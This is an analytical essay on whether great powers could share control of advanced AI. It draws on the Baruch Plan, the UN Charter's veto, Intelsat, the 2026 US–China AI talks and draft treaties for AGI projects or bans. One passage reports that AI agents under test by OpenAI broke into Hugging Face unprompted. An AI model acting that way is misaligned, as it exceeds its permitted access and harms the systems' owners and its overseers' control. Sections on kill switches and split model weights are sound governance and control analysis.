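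American actions did little to reassure the Soviet Union. The US military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting, and in August President Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, their wartime partner. On 30 December the commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

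Historians disagree about whether better terms could have won Stalin over, but it seems doubtful. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, spies had given it American designs, and its first reactor started up five days before the commission voted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but they needed four. Refusing Baruch's terms meant a few more years of weakness for Stalin, while signing would have meant giving up a Soviet bomb for good even though American scientists kept the experience of having built one. His refusal is consistent with a commitment problem, but also with simply wanting the bomb.

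Even if the Soviet Union had agreed, the plan would have met only half of the power condition, because the authority would have had no army. If a great power had seized the plants on its territory, the other members could have enforced the treaty only by going to war.

### The UN Charter and its veto

The veto that Baruch wanted to limit was then only a year old. Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five can veto any decision that isn't procedural. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may veto the use of force, including force against itself.

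The great powers accepted the Charter because of this rule. The League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and Stalin did not want the new organisation to be able to act against him in the same way. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and American officials expected senators to reject any body that could send Americans to war without American consent.

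Smaller countries, led by Australia, fought the veto at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The US Senate later approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

The founders also meant the Security Council to have armed forces. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members would sign agreements to make troops and other help available when the Council called for them. The five permanent members' chiefs of staff would sit on a Military Staff Committee to advise on using these forces.

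By 1947 the Security Council's five permanent members disagreed on the size, make-up and location of the planned UN forces. The Americans wanted about 20 divisions and a large air force, whereas the Soviets wanted about 12 divisions and far fewer aircraft. The Soviets also insisted that all five contribute identical forces. The others wanted each country to supply what it was best at, which would have made the United States the main source of air and sea power. The Soviets wanted the troops to stay in their own countries until needed, because they did not want foreign bases near Soviet borders. The talks stopped in 1948, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

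Even the American version of the force could not have subdued a great power. Western governments in the late 1940s believed the Soviet army had about 175 divisions. The Council also could not have ordered the force to fight a great power, because each one had a veto.

The nearest thing to a UN army fought in Korea. The Security Council could call for military help in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it in a dispute over which government should hold China's seat. An American general commanded the troops, most of whom were American or South Korean. Most UN members supported the operation, but Communist China, which had no seat at the UN, entered the war and forced a stalemate. So the large majority that the power condition requires may not be enough if one determined power is outside the institution.

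The veto kept the great powers inside the UN. Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League of Nations, but none of the five permanent members has left the UN. The veto has also lasted, because any amendment to the Charter needs the consent of all five. It survived the transfer of China's seat to the Communist government in 1971 and of the Soviet seat to Russia in 1991. Founders who can block changes to their own privileges may keep them for as long as the institution exists. A similar veto would make a weapons ban almost unworkable, since the states holding it would be the ones with the most dangerous weapons.

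### Intelsat

The leading power in communications satellites agreed to share control of them. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in satellites that relay telephone calls and television. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the American government could have built a worldwide network alone but chose not to.

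In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build the network with other nations. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States shared the system anyway, largely because it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and a network imposed by one country would have undermined that effort. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

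In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, an international organisation to own the network. Members put up capital and paid for the service. In return, they got a share of the profits, free access to the technical information and a say in how COMSAT ran the system. Their armed forces used separate satellites.

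Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States began with about 60%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes.

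If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra votes required for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. The Americans could then go ahead with the three non-European allies, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

Compliance was easy to check because members could hardly hide unpaid bills or a rival satellite network. This is one reason to be careful in applying the case to AI, where a state could hide a lot on computers that look like any others.

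The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in February 1969, the year the network reached every inhabited continent. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final agreement, which took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system. It also required COMSAT to give up managing the network by 1979 and allowed members to set up regional systems if they followed an agreed procedure.

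The United States promised to negotiate away its dominant position and kept its word. This is the most encouraging evidence in the four cases, because bargaining models suggest that such promises are hard to believe. But the United States had already achieved most of what it wanted, and the promise never put its security at risk. A country that controlled the world's most powerful AI would give up much more by making the same promise.

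Intelsat was also an institution of one side in the Cold War. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival network in 1971, which remained small. As regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took away business and the Cold War ended, the richer members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001, 37 years after its founding. It never had or needed any force of its own. Forethought's researchers still think its early voting rules could suit an international AGI project, though they acknowledge that the stakes would be higher.

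### Advanced AI in 2026

Private companies, not governments, built the leading AI systems, and China is close behind the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States. The smaller gap in AI might make a deal easier, since a truce is most attractive when both sides fear losing.

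Relations between the nuclear powers were a poor starting point for agreements on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, but suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements about either AI or nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

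The two governments had otherwise barely talked about AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that their last official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start another. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Washington had issued no parallel statement.

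When the two leaders met again in Washington in late September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from the Chinese side. Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

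The channel is modest so far. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. The two governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, contrasts this with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

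The US and Chinese governments might not know about an incident in time to report it. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has much more authority over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. The US government could offer to hand over its atomic bombs in 1946 because it owned them, but it would need more control over its AI companies before it could offer their systems to anyone.

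Trump and Xi met for a third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

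VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general, with Xi urging the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. An unwritten understanding leaves each side free to decide what it means and gives neither a way to check the other. Software that lets an AI system fire without a human may also be indistinguishable, from outside, from software that requires one.

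### Proposals that go further

In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union went further and called for control of the most advanced AI models. They asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify that states and companies comply, and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. The Tribune's columnist compares the proposed body with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Germany, Canada and Australia signed the call, but the United States and China did not.

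This reverses the situation in 1946, when the country with the technology proposed an international authority and its main rival refused. The signatories of the 2026 call have considerable economic power, but they control neither the leading AI companies nor the largest armed forces. They may be able to draft rules for the two leading powers but could not impose them.

American and Chinese experts have also worked on proposals together. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running US-China dialogue. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to launch a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of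 "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

These measures are meant to stop a malfunction from looking like an attack. They would not create an international inspectorate, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. The hotline might not help much in a crisis. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military line.

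*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that another country could check. The researchers caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. The great powers would need such methods for any serious AI treaty, but even perfect ones would only detect cheating, and governments would still have to decide how to respond.

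Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December, the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because the United States and China each seem to believe that they must beat the other to become the dominant military and economic power. For now, he thinks negotiators should pursue a more modest goal, an international body to set safety standards that countries would then write into their own laws.

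The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses each country's laws and regulators, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on public lists. Banks avoid the listed countries because they fear fines and the loss of access to dollars. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

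An AI version would certify countries in the same way. Its standards might require companies to accept outside safety tests, or allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process. Members could refuse to trade AI technology with countries that failed certification. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The body would check public records to see whether a country had adopted the rules, and use information from cloud computing companies and AI developers to see whether the rules were being followed. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months, and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

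This seems much more achievable than an inspectorate, but the body would probably work less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, than on others. In banking, the threat is losing access to dollars, which is severe for most countries and has the United States behind it. But China already lives with tight limits on chips, so threatening further limits may not move it much, although offering to relax them could. And it is hard to imagine the Netherlands cutting off American chipmakers because an American law fell short.

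Such a body would hold no weapons, and its members could leave. Trager does not claim that it would be an early form of world government. It would help a more ambitious institution indirectly, because officials who had spent ten years agreeing on what counts as a dangerous system would have done some of the work of defining a forbidden weapon.

### How close the four cases came

None of the four outcomes meets the power condition:

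| Body | Great powers taking part | Force it would command | Could it coerce a great power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority, as Baruch proposed it | All, if they had accepted | None of its own | In law, but only by war among its members |
| Security Council, as the Charter describes it | All five permanent members | National forces on loan | Not a permanent member |
| Intelsat | The United States and its allies | None | No |
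| US–China arrangements of 2026 | The United States and China | None | No |

The weapons-ban body would need both the right to overrule a great power and the means to do so. Baruch's authority would have had the right but not the means, while the Charter promised the Security Council forces that it could never use against a great power. Intelsat's history suggests that a leading power will share a technology when it keeps a majority of the votes and its security is not at stake. A weapons-ban body could meet neither condition.

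Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot give a reliable failure rate. Only the atomic plan and the Charter's unbuilt army were real attempts to put decisive weapons or large armed forces under common control. If such attempts succeeded half the time, two out of two would fail one time in four. These two failures also aren't independent, because the same quarrel between Washington and Moscow doomed both.

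Other cases might look more hopeful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest existing equivalent to the weapons-ban body. The United States, Russia and China all joined, inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The great powers could give up chemical weapons fairly easily because they had nuclear ones. Western governments accuse Russia of having kept and used some chemical weapons anyway.

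Other omitted cases support the opposite conclusion. In 1932 France proposed giving the League of Nations a force that would include heavy bombers, and the disarmament conference that considered it failed. So the selection of these four cases probably doesn't leave out a success. The four cases are better evidence of the terms great powers insist on than of how often they reach agreement. Great powers consistently demanded a veto or refused to join when their survival was at stake.

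### Could a shock change what states accept?

These cases all predate AGI, and most come from ordinary times. A disaster, or a belief that AGI was only months away, might make governments accept what they have always refused. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI will recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider.

Shocks have led to some agreements, but even severe ones have not always persuaded great powers to share control. The hotline of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the FATF adopted rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and the great powers would not found the UN without a veto. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which was effectively dead within six months of being presented.

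AI has already caused smaller shocks. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no human had told them to. The leaders who called for a UN body cited that breach. So far, the two great powers have responded to the year's incidents with a telephone line and an unwritten understanding.

To meet the power condition, a shock would have to persuade governments that keeping their veto was more dangerous than giving it up. An AI system that escaped everyone's control and killed many people in several countries might persuade them, since no government could hope to win by owning it. A disaster that each side blamed on the other would probably have the opposite effect. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary attributing AI-based attacks to Chinese models and calling continued American leadership the best defence. Officials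 who interpret incidents this way will respond to a worse one by competing harder.

The approach of AGI could also make agreement harder or easier. Frudd quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins", which is an argument for staying ahead. But rivals would be most willing to sign while neither knew who would get there first. That uncertainty was missing in 1946, when the Americans expected a long lead and Stalin expected to catch up.

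Even a fairly small chance that a shock would bring agreement matters over a long period. Suppose the great powers have a 0.1% chance of agreeing in an ordinary year, there is a 2% chance of a severe AI shock each year, and one shock in ten leads to agreement. The chance of agreement is then about 0.3% a year. If there is also a 2% annual risk of a war that ends the opportunity for good, the possibility of shocks raises the chance that agreement comes before war from about 5% to 13%. Much of this gain would disappear if the shocks also made war more likely.

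States also need to have a plan ready when a shock comes. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials began drafting the UN's rules in 1944, before the war ended. The FATF could act within weeks in 2001 because it had existed for twelve years.

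## Draft designs: members, votes, force and duration

If a shock made governments want a common body for AI, they would probably start from an existing draft, and there are several. All the ambitious ones require more from the United States and China than either has offered so far.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies that are among the mildest proposals: a commission of experts on risks and opportunities, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that spreads access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. A great power could join all four and keep its army and its AI companies. These bodies could help define a forbidden weapon, but they could not take it away from anyone who had it. More ambitious designs either give one body a monopoly on building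 the most powerful AI or forbid everyone to build it.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan for a shared project is in William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), a work-in-progress note that includes a plain-English draft treaty. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that the United States shared with its allies while keeping most of the votes. The project's members would build AGI together, and later superintelligence. They would need its permission to train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations).

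The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China could join, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

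Only countries would vote, in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained forbidden models or attacked members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions include what rules to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. For these, the note requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five partners. But the draft treaty at the end of the note requires only two thirds of the votes, and the American share of the votes depends on who has bought into the project:

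| Who owns the 23% on sale | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 67.5% |
| Companies only | 67.5% |
| Half countries, half companies | 59% |
| Countries only | 52% |

Under the treaty text, the United States would therefore start with enough votes to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. These figures assume that the countries in good standing can vote with their 10%, which the draft leaves unclear. If they can't, the American share would start at 78%. Giving the United States this much control looks like a drafting mistake, which adding the founders' agreement to the treaty would fix. MacAskill expects many of the draft's details to be wrong.

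China would have much less say. Even if it bought the entire 23%, the United States and the other founders would hold 67% of the votes and could outvote it whenever they all agreed. China would have to stop training its most powerful models independently. In return, it would get a share of the profits, access to chips and AI models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A government unwilling to accept permanent second place would probably reject these terms.

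If China stayed out and kept training such models, members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. Exclusion would be costly for China, but it would not force a nuclear power with its own AI industry to stop. The project would have no army, so it could enforce a weapons ban on China only if its lead in AI grew large enough to make it something like a world government.

### Why the United States might join

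The United States could probably build AGI without these partners, so MacAskill lists reasons for it to share. The partners would contribute money and researchers, and would give the project priority for chips and chipmaking machines. If current trends continue, the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Countries in good standing would receive their 10% free, so investors in the other 90% would have to cover the whole cost. If investors bought the full 90%, the United States would pay about $580 billion.

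The partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips, sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or start a rival project. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. These threats sound far-fetched now, but might not if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it alone could disempower them.

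American leaders might see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity, in which case the savings would matter most. If they instead expected AI to improve itself explosively, they would accept much larger costs, and their allies' threats would be more believable. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely in the second case but considers the first case more likely. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, adds that MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

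### If the United States defects

Suppose the project has built AGI, and the American government decides to keep it for itself. Soldiers occupy the half of the project's data centres that are in the United States. The company that built the AI is probably American too. The design has several defences against such a seizure.

The project could encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that at least six must cooperate to unlock them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a small version, three people share the secret number 7, and any two of them can recover it. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but a line through just one of them could cross the axis at any height. To require six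 of nine shares, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. If the United States stole four shares in addition to its own, it would still learn nothing about the secret.

This protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. To run the model, the founders have to unlock the weights and load them onto chips, half of which are in the United States. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work, but a government that controls the building has plenty of time to attack them. The engineers would also remember how they trained the model. If the original training took all the project's computers four months, the half in the United States could repeat it in about eight.

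Kill switches are meant to deal with this. The leaders of all the founding countries could shut down the data centres, including those in the United States. American technicians might find the switches and disconnect them before the government acted. Chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission from the other founders would be safer, because cutting the connection would shut them down.

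The founders would also have to decide how many leaders it takes to use the switch. Suppose each of the nine has a 0.5% chance per year of using it by mistake or out of spite. If any one of them can shut the project down, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 4.4% a year, or 58% over the 19 years to 2045. If it takes three, and each leader's misuse is independent of the others', the chance falls to about one in 100,000 a year. But the United States could then defect without being shut down by persuading or frightening six of its eight partners into doing nothing.

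Forethought concedes that the United States might not tolerate shared kill switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If chip ownership matched the founders' stakes in the project, the United States would own 78% of the chips. Its partners could destroy only the other 22%, which would do little to stop the United States.

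The remaining defence is an embargo on chipmaking machines and memory. It would do great damage over several years, but the seized data centres would keep running in the meantime. If AGI improved itself quickly, the embargo might come too late.

However, the safeguards only have to make defection a bad gamble, not impossible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same in both cases, so the argument depends on each extra slice being worth less than the last. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, for example, a certain 52% is worth 72% as much as the whole. The United States should then defect only if it is more than 72% sure of success.

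Divided weights and kill switches could plausibly keep its confidence below that level while AGI is new. They are less likely to do so once American agencies have worked with superintelligent systems for years and know every weakness in the safeguards. A president who valued supremacy for its own sake might also accept much worse odds.

### One builder or none

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training above a fixed limit. The paper suggests 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. MAGIC would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. It would first try to match existing AI with provably safe designs, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new ideas.

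The United States and China could lead the project, and every country that signed would share the benefits. The paper has no voting rules and explicitly leaves political feasibility aside, but it outlines how this could start, with the United States and a few other countries banning such training at home and later turning their bans into a treaty.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) focuses more on what members could do if the common body went wrong. It proposes an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites. At first the organisation would have a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up in the early 1950s. A minority of the members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb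 the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

The strategy asks France, Britain and other willing countries to announce in advance that they might intervene against dangerous AI projects, including American ones. This gives members a defence that does not depend on the organisation's honesty, but it relies on threats that could start the war they are meant to prevent. Washington seems unlikely to believe that France would bomb a data centre in Texas, and carrying out the threat to prove it would be dangerous.

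A third approach is to build no superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, contains a full draft treaty for this. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

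The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, though other states could join it later. The council could act only by consensus, even to order a surprise inspection, so each country could veto an inspection of itself. This is much like the veto in the UN Security Council. But the draft allows any member with credible evidence of forbidden work to sabotage, seize or bomb the machines as a last resort, without waiting for the council. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

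China could therefore keep American inspectors out of a data centre, but it would have agreed not to treat an American air strike on that data centre as aggression. The United States would have made the same promise to China. Neither promise seems believable. The commentary on the draft also mentions mutual kill switches, which would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Using them would be much less dangerous than bombing, provided neither side had hidden any chips.

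Any such ban gets harder to maintain over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Their draft therefore also restricts AI research, which they regret but consider necessary.

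Andrea Miotti, who helped to design MAGIC, now also favours a ban. In a 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti argues that there is no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. Miotti therefore wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international treaty against it, which members would enforce through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks this is practical as long as advanced chips come from a handful of companies and data centres are visible from space, but admits that Washington has little interest in international cooperation.

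| Design | Members | Who decides | Means of force | Duration | Needed from the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may join | United States alone on most questions | Trade exclusion, kill switches | Interim, to 2045 at the latest | United States shares control; China stops independent frontier training |
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | Not specified | Ban on other training, export controls | Not specified | Both close down rival projects |
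| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Open to all countries | Strong executive; a minority can stop it | Off-switches, strikes by members | Powers shrink as trust grows | Both place most advanced chips under common control |
| US–China draft treaty | Open to all countries | United States and China by consensus | Sanctions, sabotage, strikes by members | Unlimited, but meant to end once AI is safe | Both stop frontier training and accept monitoring |
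| Miotti's ban | Countries that sign | Not specified | Export controls, sanctions | Not specified | United States leads; China agrees or faces pressure |

None of these drafts is designed to last for millions of years. The US–China draft has "unlimited duration", but this is ordinary treaty language, and any member may leave with 12 months' notice. A country that leaves must first remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. These conditions would make leaving impractical for most governments.

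### The case for permanence

Scher and colleagues count superintelligence built too early among the disasters that cannot be allowed to happen even once. A ban that expires may only postpone such a disaster. Suppose that without a ban, there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses a weapon that kills everyone. A century-long ban would save many lives, but after it ended, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years.

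The argument is strongest for dangers that never go away. Superintelligence might become safe to build, so the ban in the draft treaty is meant to end once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. An engineered plague might also become harmless if medicine improved enough. The founders of a weapons ban would need a reason to think that the weapon would still be a threat in a thousand years, and that later generations could not be trusted to renew the ban.

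The other main argument is that good institutions need protection from bad successors. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that failing to lock in one's values can seem "morally reckless", since a fascist regime might take over later. But it adds that a fascist would have the same reason to lock out liberal democracy. The argument gives everyone who gains power, whatever their values, a reason to make it permanent, so it can't show which institutions deserve permanence.

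MacAskill has described a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A permanent rule against world conquest, for example, might keep many ways of life possible. This seems the best argument for permanence, but it supports only rules that keep choices open. It is easier to justify a ban on weapons that could kill everyone this way than a ban on philosophy meant to protect the weapons ban.

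### The case against permanence

The founders might make moral mistakes. If people in 1700 had been able to fix the world's laws forever, they might well have made slavery permanent. The risk grows with the number of rules. If each rule independently has a 95% chance of being morally sound, a treaty with one rule is probably fine, but a constitution with 20 has only a 36% chance of containing no serious moral mistake.

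Permanence could also remove the means of finding mistakes. Forethought mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If governments or parents could choose the values of every new person or AI system, they might make each generation agree with the last, leaving no dissent to suppress.

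Immanuel Kant raised a different objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that rival states, even with the danger of war between them, were better than a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government spreads over more territory, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He therefore preferred a voluntary federation of free states.

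AI weakens only the last part of this argument. Loyal AI officials could apply a law equally strictly everywhere, so a world government need not fall apart because of its size. But the collapse that Kant feared would also have ended the despotism, which without it might never end. A body that enforced only a weapons ban would be far from a world monarchy, but it would be strong enough to become one, and if it did, its subjects would have no neighbouring state to flee to.

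In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. One power could take over and impose its own values, or competition among many groups could gradually favour values that help groups survive and spread. MacAskill wants to restrain competition so that people have time, perhaps centuries, to reason about what is good, and he suggests limiting the population of any one country. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. He also guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition than under continued competition.

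Hanson suspects that many people favour such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. MacAskill argues, in passages Hanson quotes, that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally better, and that if nobody limits the competition, the ideologies that produce the most military power will suppress the others. Both dangers seem real. Hanson's objection would apply less to a weapons-ban body that stopped groups from destroying one another but let them compete through trade, migration and argument. But to stay dominant, the body would also have to prevent rivals from matching its strength, and that could become an excuse to restrict almost any successful society.

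### How short terms become long

A government could last a million years without planning that far ahead. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

The doubling makes an enormous difference. If terms stay at 10 years, a regime has to survive 100,000 of them to last a million years. If each term is twice as long as the one before, it has to survive only 17:

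| Chance of surviving each term | Million years with 10-year terms | Million years with doubling terms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | effectively zero | 17% |
| 99% | effectively zero | 84% |
| 99.9% | effectively zero | 98% |

The difficulty is keeping the chance of failure per term constant as the terms grow longer. Surviving a 40-year term with 99% probability requires a much lower annual risk than surviving a 10-year term with the same probability. The regime therefore has to improve its surveillance, AI systems and defences fast enough to halve the annual risk with each new term. AGI might make that possible for a while, but nobody has shown that this could continue for 17 terms.

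Control can deepen as well as last longer. A group might begin by staying in office, then protect certain laws, and then the values behind them. The weapons-ban body's control could also deepen without anyone intending it. The body might start by inspecting factories, then watch chemists, and finally restrict the teaching of chemistry, and each step could look like a small extension of the last.

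In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes using the same process for good ends. "Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on track to reach a nearly best outcome. The leading country might pause its most advanced AI work for a month, and by the end its leaders might see that they needed another month, then several more. Or it might invite all countries to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and go on negotiating.

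In a comment, Jacob Watts objected that such a convention would also fit a world that locks itself in for longer and longer periods. Watts added that the causes differ, because rulers who want power have the same motive at every renewal, while people who are reflecting may change their minds, so it is less clear why their pauses should keep getting longer. A practical test might be whether the people who decide on an extension also benefit from it, since a council that votes to prolong its own powers deserves more suspicion than a parliament that votes to prolong someone else's.

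### Would an expiry date prevent this?

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument to James Madison, writing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He had worked out from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years. That reason for choosing 19 years would disappear if people stopped ageing or AI systems could vote. Calendar time might also be the wrong measure if AI made society change ten times as fast, since 20 years would then bring two centuries of change. An alternative is to let a law expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

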